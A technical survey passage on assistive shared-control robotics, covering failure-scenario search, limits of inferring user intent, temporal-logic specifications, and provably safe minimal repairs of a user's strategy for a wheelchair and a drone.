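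Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023), in *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, made the search more efficient by training a neural network to predict how a scenario will turn out. The search runs on these predictions first, then simulates the most promising scenarios and uses the results to retrain the network. In the two-bottle task, the times in all the cells added up to about 21,400 seconds, out of a possible 25,000. With the same number of simulations, MAP-Elites reached 11,800 and random sampling 9,600. The new method also found failures with a nearly perfect user and bottles far apart, where MAP-Elites had found none. Bhatt and colleagues recreated four failures on a real arm, but all four came from a different task, in which a person and a robot label and stamp packages side by side. They also found mistakes in their own software this way, including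 errors in the file describing the robot's dimensions.

In a later review, *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (2024), Nikolaidis reports that the group used the failures from the two-bottle task to improve the robot's cost function. He also writes that the robot never ran out of time when the bottles were more than a certain distance apart, however noisy the user's input. This seems to conflict with the failures that Bhatt and colleagues found at large distances. Designers have reason to be wary of any such threshold, because an empty region on the map only means that no search has found a failure there yet.

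### What a person's inputs cannot reveal

Better code can fix a badly shaped cost function, but some errors in inferring goals would remain even with perfect code and unlimited data. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by two unknowns: a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns R into actions and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

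For any reward function, some planner produces exactly the observed behaviour. Someone who keeps steering towards the left cup may want it and steer well, want the right cup and consistently steer the wrong way, or want neither and move the stick out of habit. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's behaviour perfectly, so observing more of it cannot show which explanation is right.

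They show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation. One explanation is that the person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they do, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This is hardly longer than a description of the behaviour itself. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds very little length, so "wants the left cup and steers well" is about as simple as "wants to avoid the left cup and does the opposite of what would be best". They give only a qualitative argument that the true explanation is longer than degenerate ones like the first, and state it as a conjecture. The conclusion about reversed rewards doesn't depend on that conjecture.

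To infer intent, a program needs assumptions about how people err that it cannot learn from their behaviour. Maximum-entropy IRL assumes that mistakes are random and that worse mistakes are rarer. This is sensible for slips of the hand, but it doesn't fit a user whose errors all go the same way. In the two-object example, the model assumes that someone who wants the left object will press "right" 20% of the time. Suppose such a user's hand pulls to the right, so that half the presses come out as "right". If the robot hand has not moved much, then after 20 presses the program assigns a probability of 0.94 to the wrong object, and further input raises that probability.

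How much this matters depends on what the model is used for. The competing explanations all predict the same behaviour, so an engineer who only needs to predict what the user will do, as in the wheelchair proof, can use any of them. An assistant that tries to give people what they want needs the correct explanation. Even for prediction, the choice may matter, because their predictions may differ once the assistance puts the user in situations the recordings did not cover.

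Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study how wrong an inferred reward can be when a program uses a specific but slightly wrong model of the user. They measure the error on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the true and inferred rewards rank all strategies in the same order.

For the usual models, including maximum-entropy IRL, an arbitrarily small error in the observed behaviour can lead to an error close to 1 in the inferred preferences. This can happen when the person hardly cares about the outcome. Someone who slightly prefers the left cup behaves almost like someone who slightly prefers the right, so a tiny change in the data can reverse the inferred preference. The error measure depends only on rankings, so it counts this reversal as a huge error, even though the person loses little by getting the other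 cup.

Other cases are more worrying. The discount rate describes how much less a reward counts when it comes one step later, and Skalse and Abate prove that even a slightly wrong rate can lead to an error of 0.5, which is very large on this scale. Suppose the program assumes that a reward keeps 98% of its value with each step of delay. It then cannot tell whether the person gains 980 on entering a corridor and loses 1,000 on leaving it a step later, because the two cancel at that rate. If the true figure is 99%, the loss counts as 990 on entry, so the inferred reward can include a false penalty of 10 for using the corridor. With larger sums, the false penalty can outweigh everything the person cares about. A similar result holds for a slightly wrong model of how the robot moves, such as how often a wheelchair slips.

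These theorems describe the worst case over all possible rewards, but an assistant that considers only rewards based on the distance to one of two cups cannot infer strange rewards in corridors. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the rewards in this way may make their results less severe, provided the true reward is still among those allowed. For this assistant, that condition holds only if the user wants one of the two cups.

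One common error, harmless by their measure, is to misjudge how consistently people choose the better action, a parameter often called the temperature in models of noisy users. This error leaves the ranking of strategies unchanged but changes the robot's confidence. Suppose the user is half as consistent as the model assumes, so that differences in cost affect their choices half as much. After two presses of "left", the correct probability for the left object is 0.74, but the program calculates 0.88. Since the robot in the example turns at 0.75, it turns one press too early.

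### Bounds for learned assistance

Most proved guarantees for learned assistance concern the learning rather than the robot's motion. One kind bounds how much worse the assistant may do because it has misjudged what the user wants. Bayesian IRL keeps a probability distribution over cost functions instead of a single estimate. For each cost function drawn from this distribution, a program can compute the loss, which is how much more the assistant's choice costs than an alternative. After 59 draws, we can have 95% confidence that the loss is no greater than the largest one found for at least 95% of the distribution.

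With only two goals, the calculation needs no sampling. After two presses of "left", the probability that the user wants the right object is 0.123. If they do, moving left has a cost 3 higher than moving forward; if they want the left object, moving left is the better choice. The loss compared with moving forward is therefore zero with a probability of 0.877, and a designer who wants 95% confidence has to quote a bound of 3. Any error in the user model carries over to this bound. The bound also covers collisions only if the cost function includes them, and it then combines them with delay in a single number, so a small bound may still allow a considerable risk of a crash.

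Conformal calibration works even if the program's probabilities are wrong. The designers collect n past trials in which they know the user's goal and record a score for each, such as 1 minus the probability that the program gave to the true goal at a fixed moment. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold, where α is the error rate they will accept. In a new trial, the program lists every goal with a score no higher than the threshold. The list contains the true goal with probability at least 1 − α if the new trial is exchangeable with the old ones, which roughly means that it comes from the same conditions.

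With 99 trials and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th score. If that score is 0.8, the program lists every goal with a probability of at least 0.2. In the two-object example, the list after the first press contains both objects, with probabilities of 0.727 and 0.273. A robot that acts only when the list contains one goal would wait. If the designers calibrate for after the second press and get the same threshold, the list then contains only the left object.

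The 95% is an average over trials, so the list may be wrong much more often for a particular user, such as the one whose hand pulls to the right. The figure also stops being valid if people steer differently once the assistance is on, unless the designers recorded their trials with it running. It covers only which goals are on the list and doesn't limit the path the robot takes to them.

Tung and colleagues change the scene instead of the program. If two cups stand close together, the same movement could be meant for either, so they arrange the objects to make the user's movements easier to tell apart. In their model, the user always steers straight towards one goal, with random noise added to each input. The program judges goals by the size of the detour, much like Dragan and Srinivasa's shortcut. For each wrong goal g, they calculate the margin, which is the logarithm of how many times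 more likely the true goal is than g. If m is the margin without noise and v is the variance that the noise adds, then the slack is

slack = m − z × √v,

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α/(M − 1), and M is the number of objects. If the slack is positive for every wrong goal, the program picks the true one with probability at least 1 − α.

Suppose m is 3 and √v is 1.2. With two objects and α = 0.05, z is 1.645 and the slack is 1.03. With eight objects and the same margins, z rises to 2.45 and the slack falls to 0.06. In practice the margins would shrink too, because eight objects stand closer together. Tung and colleagues search for the arrangement with the largest worst-case slack, using a variant of MAP-Elites, the algorithm that Fontaine and Nikolaidis used to find failures.

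The tests used six simulated scenes. In the five scenes with two to five objects, the best layout had positive slack and the program always identified the right object, compared with 88% to 100% of the time for random layouts. The benefit was mainly in accuracy. On a desk with three objects, the program took 9.4 seconds to decide with the best layout and 6.9 seconds with random ones. In the scene with eight objects, even the best layout had a slack of −0.99, so the guarantee does not apply. The paper gives conflicting results for this scene, with accuracy rising from 25% to 54% in a table and from 67% to 97% in the text.

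The theorem assumes Gaussian noise, which has no upper limit, although Tung and colleagues call the noise bounded. It also treats the margin as a linear function of where the hand ends up, and assumes that the user never changes their mind, that the goal is on a known list, and that the user alone moves the hand while the program is deciding. The simulated users behaved just as the model assumes, and Tung and colleagues report no study with real users. In practice, people tend to keep similar things together, and that arrangement makes their intentions hard to read.

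A bound on goal inference does not limit the risk of collision when the robot moves towards the wrong object. Suppose the robot identifies the right goal with probability 0.95, and its motion towards the right object has at most a 1% risk of collision. If every motion towards a wrong object could end in a collision, the overall risk could be as high as 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%. If the designers can instead show that the motion towards every object on the table has a risk of at most 1%, the overall risk stays within 1% whichever object the robot chooses, and identifying the right goal affects only how useful the help is.

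## Writing the requirement as a formal specification

A computer can check a limit such as "at most a 1% risk of collision" only if it is written precisely. Engineers write such limits in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) introduces linear temporal logic (LTL), the version that the wheelchair papers use.

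An LTL formula is built from simple statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the chair is at the exit" or "the chair and the cleaner share a cell". A trip produces a sequence of steps, and the formula defines which sequences are acceptable. It joins the simple statements with "and", "or", "not" and "implies", and with four operators about time.

| Operator | Symbols | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
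| next p | X p or ○ p | p holds at the next step |
| eventually p | F p or ◇ p | p holds now or at some later step |
| always p | G p or □ p | p holds now and at every later step |
| p until q | p U q | q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that |

The wheelchair's formula is

(not crash) until exit.

"Always not crash" would be too weak, because a chair that stayed in a safe corner forever would satisfy it. "Eventually exit" would allow the chair to hit the cleaner on the way. "Until" rules out both, because it requires the chair to reach the exit without crashing first. But it forbids crashes only before the chair reaches the exit, so the trip still counts as a success if the cleaner is standing in the exit cell when the chair arrives. Writing "(not crash) until (exit and not crash)" rules out this case too.

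In the second case study of Cubuktepe and colleagues, a drone has to visit three regions in turn, forever, while avoiding enemy aircraft and restricted zones. "Always eventually region 1" means that the drone keeps coming back to region 1, because at every step another visit still lies ahead. Three such formulas would ensure endless visits to all three regions, but in any order. If the regions don't overlap, the following five lines together also fix the order:

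eventually region 1

always (region 1 implies ((not region 3) until region 2))

always (region 2 implies ((not region 1) until region 3))

always (region 3 implies ((not region 2) until region 1))

always (not crash and not restricted zone).

The second line requires a drone that has visited region 1 to go on to region 2 without entering region 3 first. "Region 1 implies next region 2" would be wrong because "next" means the following time step, and the flight takes many steps.

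The meaning of "next" depends on what the designers count as a step. Tumova and colleagues use "always (kitchen implies next meeting room)" for a robot that must go straight from the kitchen to the meeting room. In their model, a new step begins only when one of the simple statements becomes true or false. If the designers instead recorded the robot's position every second, a robot that spent two seconds in the kitchen would violate the same formula.

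### Thresholds and limits on cost

The chair slips and the cleaner moves at random, so there may be no strategy that satisfies the formula on every trip. Designers therefore require a minimum probability:

P≥0.7 [(not crash) until exit].

They can also limit an expected cost. With time as the cost, E≤20 [eventually exit] means the chair takes at most 20 steps on average to reach the exit. This still allows some very long trips, since the average is 20 if 95% of trips take 10 steps and 5% take 210. A user who can't wait that long needs a deadline, such as a probability of at least 0.9 of arriving within 30 steps. The designers must also decide how to count trips that end in a crash. In the equations of Jansen and colleagues, a trip that gets stuck anywhere but at the goal has infinite cost, so any chance of getting stuck violates the limit. If the clock stopped at a crash instead, crashing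 early would lower the average.

For quantities that change continuously, engineers can use signal temporal logic, which has time limits in seconds and measures the margin by which a movement meets or misses the requirement. If the chair has to stay at least 0.5 metres from the cleaner for a minute, a closest approach of 0.7 metres gives a margin of 0.2, and a closest approach of 0.4 metres gives a margin of −0.1. However, according to Tumova and colleagues, computing a strategy for such a formula is in general undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every case.

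The logic works with any threshold, so choosing one is a judgement about acceptable risk. At the demonstration value of 0.7, someone who makes four trips a day could have more than one failure a day. Reducing this to one a year would require a threshold of about 0.9993. For a real chair, the user and those responsible for their care have at least as good a claim to make this choice as the engineer.

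A single threshold also treats a crash and a failure to arrive as equally bad. Designers can set a separate threshold for each, for example by requiring a crash probability of at most 0.01 and an arrival probability of at least 0.9. Both wheelchair papers explain how to add more requirements of this kind.

In some rooms, no strategy meets a stricter threshold, and the designers then have to relax the requirement or change the robot. Even where a strategy exists, it may take more control away from the user. In the drone study, with a limit of 20 on the expected time, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 increased the largest change to the operator's action probabilities from 0.38 to 0.60.

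Risks also add up over repeated tasks. The formula that Cubuktepe and colleagues give for the drone covers one leg of the patrol, such as the flight from region 3 back to region 1. If every leg just meets a threshold of 0.7 and the legs are independent, the drone has a 34% chance of completing three legs and a 3% chance of completing ten. For the endless patrol in the five lines above, any fixed risk per leg reduces the probability of success to zero.

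### From the formula to a combined model

A program can't check infinitely many possible trips one by one. It first translates the formula into an automaton, which has a finite number of states and keeps track of progress. Suppose the wheelchair user has to collect a bag from a desk before leaving. The formula is

eventually (desk and eventually exit),

and the automaton needs three states: 0 for "nothing done yet", 1 for "desk visited" and 2 for "exit reached after the desk". Arriving at the desk changes the state from 0 to 1, and arriving at the exit then changes it from 1 to 2. Arriving at the exit in state 0 changes nothing. Adding "no crash" to the formula requires a fourth state for failed trips, which the automaton never leaves.

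Next, the program combines the automaton with the MDP by pairing their states. A state of the combined model, or product, might be "chair in the corner, cleaner by the door, desk visited". The chair and the cleaner move with the same probabilities as before, and the automaton's state changes according to where they end up. A trip satisfies the formula exactly when it reaches a pair in which the automaton is in state 2. The program therefore only has to calculate the probability of reaching such a pair, which is a routine problem for an MDP.

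For example, the chair might start in the middle of a three-cell corridor, with the desk on the left and the exit on the right. There is no cleaner, the chair never slips, and the trip ends at the exit. If the chair goes left and then right twice, it passes through the pairs (middle, 0), (desk, 1), (middle, 1) and (exit, 2), which is a success. If it goes right first, it reaches (exit, 0), which is a failure. Only these five of the nine possible pairs occur.

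An endless patrol has no final state, so its automaton has accepting states that the drone's path must pass through infinitely often. The program looks for accepting end components, which are parts of the combined model where the drone can stay forever and keep returning to an accepting state without breaking a rule. Once the drone is in one, some strategy keeps it there and satisfies the formula with probability 1. The program therefore again computes how likely the drone is to reach certain states, in this case those in accepting end components.

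The combined model can have as many states as the number of MDP states times the number of automaton states. With the desk and the no-crash rule, the wheelchair's 2,304 states become up to 9,216. If the user had to visit ten places in a fixed order, the automaton would need 11 states. If the user could visit them in any order, it would need 1,024 states, one for each possible set of places already visited, and the combined model would have about 2.4 million. The MDP grows quickly too, since a second cleaner with 48 possible positions would multiply its states by 48.

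In the worst case, the automaton grows exponentially with the length of the formula, and for some formulas in an MDP it grows doubly exponentially. Automata are usually much smaller in practice. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) used 21 test problems, and the largest automaton had 25 states. The MDPs were also small, with at most 122 states.

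### What rewards can and cannot express

Many planning and learning methods maximize a reward instead of satisfying a formula. In the corridor, no reward attached to the three cells and the moves between them can express the task. For any such reward, at least one strategy with the highest discounted total always makes the same move in the same cell. From the middle cell, that strategy either always goes left and never reaches the exit, or always goes right and misses the desk. A chair that chooses at random, going left from the middle with probability 0.99, collects the bag on 99% of trips but takes about 200 steps on average instead of 3. No reward on the cells makes this random strategy better than both fixed ones.

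In the combined model, the middle cell becomes two states, one before and one after the visit to the desk, and the best move can differ between them. A reward of 1 for reaching (exit, 2) is then enough. Rewards on the original states fail because those states don't record whether the robot has visited the desk, and the automaton adds that record.

Hahn and colleagues showed that an earlier method of taking rewards directly from the automaton can choose the wrong strategy, even in the combined model. That method, by Sadigh and colleagues, gives a positive reward for each accepting transition and a negative one for each forbidden transition. Cubuktepe and colleagues cite Hahn and colleagues for the broader claim that a reward structure cannot capture temporal logic constraints in general.

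One problem is that the reward depends on how often the robot does something good, while the formula requires only that the robot keep doing it, however rarely. Suppose a drone can either take a safe route that passes over region 1 every ten steps forever, or take a gamble that has a 0.5 probability of keeping it over region 1 forever and otherwise never gets it there. With a reward of 1 for each step over the region, the safe route earns 0.1 per step on average and the gamble earns 0.5. Maximising the average reward therefore means choosing the gamble, although only the safe route is certain to satisfy "always eventually region 1".

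The recipe also fails when a task can succeed in more than one way. In one of the paper's examples, a robot may settle in either of two goal cells, but each version of the reward function rewards only one of them. A robot that reaches the other goal cell leaves it to try for the rewarded one. If each move is equally likely to go either way, the robot ends up in a forbidden cell one time in three, even though it could have avoided that cell with certainty.

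Hahn and colleagues then construct a reward that works. At every accepting transition, the trip ends with a small probability, and the robot receives a reward of 1 only if the trip ends this way. A robot that takes the safe route is sure to receive the reward eventually, while one that takes the gamble receives it half the time. They prove that if the probability of ending is small enough, the best strategy for this reward also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula. Learning is slow because the reward arrives late, and the same group proposed a remedy in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (2020). *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gives another translation that preserves the best strategies, using average rewards that depend on a memory of past events.

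Rewards on a suitable combined model are therefore often enough, and the wheelchair doesn't need the desk's extra memory. If a crash ends the trip, a reward of 1 at the exit is enough to find the strategy with the highest probability of arriving safely. But the designers want a probability of at least 0.7 and, beyond that, as little interference with the user as possible. A specification sets the 0.7 minimum directly. A single reward for both safety and closeness to the user's commands would bring back the hidden exchange rate that a collision penalty has in a cost function.

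### Who writes the specification

In the wheelchair studies, the researchers wrote the specification, including the destination. If a user decides to stop at the window, the assistance is still designed to bring them to the exit, and a trip that ends at the window violates the formula. Jansen and colleagues suggest that future systems could derive the specification from a prediction of the user's goal. This would connect formal methods with intent inference, but if the prediction were wrong, the proof would be about the wrong destination.

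A formula restricts only what it includes. If it omits comfort or the user's wish to keep away from other people, the program may sacrifice either one to meet the rest of the specification. A formula can also require less than it seems to. "Always (stop button implies eventually stopped)" allows the chair to stop a minute after the user presses the button, because "eventually" has no deadline.

Even specialists make mistakes when they write formal specifications. Tumova and colleagues describe a robot that has to stay off an epoxy floor, but their formula contains "not always epoxy" where they mean "always not epoxy". As printed, it lets the robot drive on the epoxy as long as it is somewhere else at least once. In a worked example, Cubuktepe and colleagues require a probability of at least 0.21 of reaching an unsafe state. Their numbers make sense only for "at most 0.21", which is the wording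 in the earlier paper by Jansen and colleagues. Such misprints are harmless on the page, but a synthesis program given the second formula would look for a strategy that provably reaches the unsafe state at least 21% of the time. The proof would be correct, because it checks the strategy against the formula rather than against what the designers meant.

Some tools let people write requirements in structured English or draw them on a screen. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2026) argues that specifications for complex tasks are often too difficult for non-experts to provide, and proposes learning them from examples of the task instead.

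### Learning specifications from demonstrations

*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) tested this idea on a grid with coloured tiles. The robot already had the rule that it must reach a recharging tile and never touch lava. Five demonstrations were meant to teach it that, after stepping in water, it must also visit a drying tile before it recharges.

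Their program looks for a rule that the demonstrations obey but random movement would usually break. Suppose all five demonstrations obey two candidate rules, and random movement obeys the first 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time. The program then rates the second rule about 59,000 (9⁵) times as likely as the first. It picked exactly the right rule out of 930 candidates in about 95 seconds. The researchers had generated the candidates from a pattern that included the right answer and tested only this one task, so the result gives no general error rate.

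They also show that a specification such as "never touch lava" has an advantage over learned rewards because it means the same thing on every map. On a similar grid without water, rewards learned by maximum-entropy IRL took the robot safely to a recharging tile. After the researchers removed one of the recharging tiles, the same rewards led the robot through lava. A different discount rate would have prevented this, but somebody would have had to find it.

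Later work made the search faster and more general. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) reduced the computing time from exponential to polynomial in the length of a demonstration. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) describes a program that builds automata without a list of candidate formulas. It learned the drying rule from one or two demonstrations, but its automata differed from the correct one in places where the demonstrations were consistent with both. According to the paper, no program can learn that a task includes avoiding a hazard if the hazard is absent from the place where people demonstrate the task, unless the program has further information.

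Watanabe and colleagues deal with this by having designers write the safety rules by hand and learning only the rest. Their program enforces the rules throughout learning, so the learned automaton never permits behaviour that breaks them. It can still permit a hazard that the designers forgot.

Recordings may also contain errors, for instance from a faulty sensor. In *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) consider all the sequences that differ from a recording in a limited number of readings, and require the formula to fit at least one of them. In their tests, the resulting formulas were closer to the correct ones than those from earlier methods.

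### Translating plain language

It would be easier still for users to say what they want and have a language model write the formula. Tumova and colleagues report growing interest in this, including a 2025 method by Wang and colleagues that comes with guarantees on the translation, but they quote no error rates. Even an error rate per sentence would understate how often a whole specification contains a mistake. If a model translated each sentence correctly 95% of the time and its errors were independent, a ten-sentence specification would be entirely correct only about 60% of the time.

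A sentence may also have several meanings. "Visit the desk and the exit" may or may not mean that the desk must come first, and the two readings lead to different automata. Even a perfect translation leaves out whatever the user forgot to mention.

L*LM (2024) combines a plain-language description of the task with demonstrations and with examples people have marked as right or wrong. The program queries a language model with simple questions about the task, allowing the answers "yes", "no" or "unsure", and builds an automaton from the answers. Both the description and the option to answer "unsure" improved the results. The automaton always matches the marked examples, so a wrong answer from the language model cannot turn a trip the user marked as a failure into a success. The automaton can still be wrong about unmarked trips.

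## Computing assistance that provably meets the specification

When a user's own steering would break the specification, Jansen et al. and Cubuktepe et al. look for the smallest change that would make it comply. The designers first estimate the user's strategy from recorded commands. A program then computes a repaired strategy, the closest one to the user's that meets the specification. Finally, the designers use the blending formula to work out how the assistant must act so that its commands and the user's together produce the repaired strategy. All of this happens before the trip, so while the wheelchair is moving, the system only looks up a few probabilities and samples an action, which takes almost no time.

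Both papers measure closeness by the deviation δ, the largest difference between the two strategies in the probability of any action in any state. If δ is 0.1, an action the user would take 60% of the time has a probability between 50% and 70% under the other strategy.

Nobody could write down the probabilities of four actions in each of 2,304 states, so five people steered the wheelchair and three flew the drone in a simulator. Maximum-entropy IRL turned each person's commands into a separate human strategy. The features were mainly distances, such as those to the cleaner and the exit for the wheelchair, and those to the nearest enemy aircraft, restricted zone and target region for the drone.

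### Repairing a strategy by hand

Jansen and colleagues illustrate the method with a five-state model. The robot starts in state 0, where a risky action leads to state 1 with probability 0.6 and a careful action does so with probability 0.4. Otherwise the run ends harmlessly. In state 1, the robot again has a risky and a careful action, which lead to a bad state with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, respectively.

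If the robot takes the risky action with probability p in state 0, it reaches state 1 with probability 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), or 0.4 + 0.2p. If it takes the risky action with probability q in state 1, then

chance of the bad state = (0.4 + 0.2p) × (0.4 + 0.2q).

This chance is 0.36 if the robot always takes the risky action and 0.16 if it never does. The specification allows at most 0.21. If the user picks between the actions at random, p = q = 0.5 and the chance is 0.25, so the strategy needs repair.

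One repair leaves state 0 unchanged and lowers q to 0.1. This gives 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.21, with a deviation of 0.4. Another lowers both p and q to 0.291, where 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.291 is the square root of 0.21. Its deviation is 0.209, and no other repair has a smaller one. Spreading the changes out reduces the deviation because only the largest change counts, even though the two changes add up to 0.417, slightly more than the single change of 0.4.

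The repaired strategy still takes the risky action 29% of the time, although the careful one is always available. Always taking the careful action would reduce the chance of the bad state to 0.16, but it would depart from the user's choices by 0.5. The method makes the robot only as safe as the specification requires, so designers who want less risk have to lower the limit. If they lower it below 0.16, no repair exists.

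### Counting visits instead of multiplying probabilities

The formula for the bad state contains the product of p and q, and in larger models such products are everywhere. For each state s, the chance of reaching the bad state satisfies

chance from s = Σ (probability of the action in s) × (average chance from the states it leads to), with the sum taken over all actions.

Both factors are unknown, because the chances depend on the strategy being computed. Jansen and colleagues wrote the whole problem as a nonlinear program and proved that its optimal solutions are exactly the closest repairs, but their solver could handle only very small examples. They also say that the problem becomes linear if all the requirements are limits on expected cost. That claim relies on an equation that omits the action's probability from one term, and restoring it brings back the products of unknowns.

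For the wheelchair, they used a greedy method instead. It starts from the Markov chain produced by the human strategy and changes its probabilities in small steps until the chain meets the specification. The program then calculates the chance of success from each state and inserts these numbers into the equation above. This leaves only the action probabilities unknown, so a linear program can find the strategy closest to the human's that has these chances of success. (A linear program is an optimization problem in which the variables are only added together or multiplied by fixed numbers, and good solvers exist for very large ones.) The result meets the specification, but a closer repair may exist, because the first stage has already fixed the chance of success from each state.

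Cubuktepe and colleagues avoid the products by using different variables, called occupancy measures. For each state s and action a, the occupancy measure x(s, a) is the expected number of times the robot takes action a in state s. In the five-state example, the robot acts in state 0 exactly once, so the repaired strategy has x(0, risky) = 0.2913 and x(0, careful) = 0.7087. It reaches state 1 in 45.83% of runs, which gives x(1, risky) = 0.1335 and x(1, careful) = 0.3248. A wheelchair can return to the same cell, so its expected counts may exceed 1.

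In these variables, the rules of the example are linear:

x(0, risky) + x(0, careful) = 1

x(1, risky) + x(1, careful) = 0.6 × x(0, risky) + 0.4 × x(0, careful)

0.6 × x(1, risky) + 0.4 × x(1, careful) ≤ 0.21.

The first two lines require the robot to act in each state as often as it arrives there, and the third is the specification. Dividing each count by the total for its state gives the strategy, for example 0.1335 / 0.4583 = 0.2913 in state 1. Limiting the expected cost adds one linear constraint, which caps the sum of each count times the cost of its action.

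The deviation needs a constraint too. If X(s) is the total count for state s, then for every action

|x(s, a) − X(s) × the user's probability of a| ≤ δ × X(s).

Both versions of the paper print this formula with the user's probability inside the sum over actions. This placement is correct only if the user's probabilities are all equal, as they are in the example, so an implementation needs the form above.

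### Searching for the smallest deviation

The deviation constraint still contains one product, δ × X(s). But if δ is fixed, at 0.25 for example, everything is linear, and a solver can either find a repair with at most that deviation or show that none exists. Such a problem is called quasiconvex. For every fixed δ, the permitted counts form a convex set, so any weighted average of two permitted solutions is also permitted. The solver therefore can't get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, which can happen with the 2016 program.

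A repair that is possible with one δ is also possible with any larger δ, so the program can find the smallest workable δ by bisection. It starts with the range from 0 to 1, tests the midpoint, and keeps the half that contains the smallest workable δ. The first five tests for the five-state example are as follows.

| δ tested | Lowest possible chance of the bad state | Within 0.21? | Remaining range for δ |
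|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.160 | yes | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.203 | yes | 0 to 0.25 |
| 0.125 | 0.226 | no | 0.125 to 0.25 |
| 0.1875 | 0.214 | no | 0.1875 to 0.25 |
| 0.21875 | 0.208 | yes | 0.1875 to 0.21875 |

Ten tests narrow the range to about 0.001. Cubuktepe and colleagues prove that the result has the smallest possible deviation, up to the chosen precision, and that the computing time grows polynomially with the size of the MDP. The program keeps the latest repair that passed, so stopping early gives a strategy that is further from the user's but still meets the specification. The researchers separately checked the finished strategies with PRISM, a widely used program for verifying Markov models.

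They also suggest comparing the counts instead of the probabilities. This gives more weight to states that the robot visits often, and because the differences are linear in the counts, a single linear program is enough. In the example, the closest repair by this measure has p = 0.357 and q = 0.227. It changes state 1 more than state 0 because the robot reaches state 1 in only about half the runs. For a wheelchair user, this would mean milder corrections along the usual route and possibly very strong ones in a corner the chair seldom enters. The papers don't test which kind of correction people prefer.

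### From the repaired strategy to the assistant

Once the repaired strategy is known, rearranging the blending formula gives the assistant's strategy:

assistant's probability = (repaired probability − b × user's probability) / (1 − b).

In the example, with b = 0.5 in both states, the assistant takes the risky action with probability (0.291 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.083. With a lower b, the assistant has more of the control, so it can take the risky action more often and still meet the specification. At b = 0.582, it must always be careful. Above that value, the formula gives a negative probability, because the user's share alone leads to too many risky actions for any assistant to offset.

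Jansen and colleagues tabulate the results for three values of b. The repaired strategy is the same in all three cases, and so is the chance of the bad state. For the user, however, the difference would be large. If the system draws at random whose action to follow, the robot does something other than what the user has just commanded this often:

| User's share b | Assistant's probability of the risky action | Robot departs from the command |
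|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.291 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.268 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 25% |
| 0.582 | 0 | 21% |

All four rows have the same δ of 0.209, even though in the first the robot ignores the joystick and just produces risky actions at the right rate. A small δ therefore means that the robot behaves much as the user would on average, but not that it obeys the user. Choosing the largest b that works in each state preserves as much of the user's control as possible. The 2016 paper does this by making b a variable and maximizing it, which gives 0.582.

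The largest workable b in a state is the smallest ratio of repaired probability to user probability across all actions, so b can be very low even when the repair is slight. Suppose the user would drive towards the cleaner with probability 0.02 and the repair reduces this to zero. The deviation is only 0.02, but b must be zero because any positive share would let some of those commands through.

Cubuktepe and colleagues choose b in advance, giving the user a smaller share in states where the human strategy is less likely to succeed, and then compute the repair without using b. This procedure doesn't rule out a negative probability for the assistant, so designers have to check for one. They could also prevent it by requiring x(s, a) to be at least b(s) × X(s) × the user's probability of a. This condition is also linear, so the bisection would still work, though the smallest possible δ might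 be larger.

### Results for the wheelchair and the drone

The wheelchair user's human strategy reached the exit safely with probability 0.546, and the repair had to raise this to at least 0.7. The greedy method did so with a deviation of 0.145 and the quasiconvex method with 0.031. The 2016 paper gives 0.27 for the greedy repair of what appears to be the same human strategy, with no explanation of the difference. A change of three percentage points per action is enough because it applies at every step. If the risk were spread evenly over the 14 moves of the shortest route, it would only have to fall from 4.2% to 2.5% per move.

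The greedy blended strategy in the 2016 paper also exceeded the specification, succeeding with probability 0.747 when 0.7 was enough. Part of its larger deviation added safety that the specification did not require.

After computing the assistance, Jansen and colleagues had the same participant steer again with the assistant's commands blended in. They report that the assistant corrected most of the participant's deliberately bad choices. They give no success rate for these runs, so the figure of 0.747 applies only to the modelled user.

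Cubuktepe and colleagues compared the two methods on larger grids, still with one moving obstacle. The third column from the right shows how long the quasiconvex method took to find a closer repair than the greedy method did.

| States | Greedy method: time | Greedy method: δ | Quasiconvex method: time to beat greedy δ | Quasiconvex method: total time | Quasiconvex method: δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
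| 2,304 | 14 s | 0.145 | 8 s | 31 s | 0.031 |
| 14,400 | 251 s | 0.339 | 91 s | 452 s | 0.050 |
| 40,000 | 913 s | 0.373 | 336 s | 1,682 s | 0.048 |

The quasiconvex method is better in every row, since it surpasses the greedy method's result in less than two-thirds of the time and then keeps improving. But from the first row to the last, its computing time rises 53-fold, to 28 minutes, while the number of states rises only 17-fold. That wait is acceptable if the room stays the same, but not if someone moves the furniture and wants to set off immediately.

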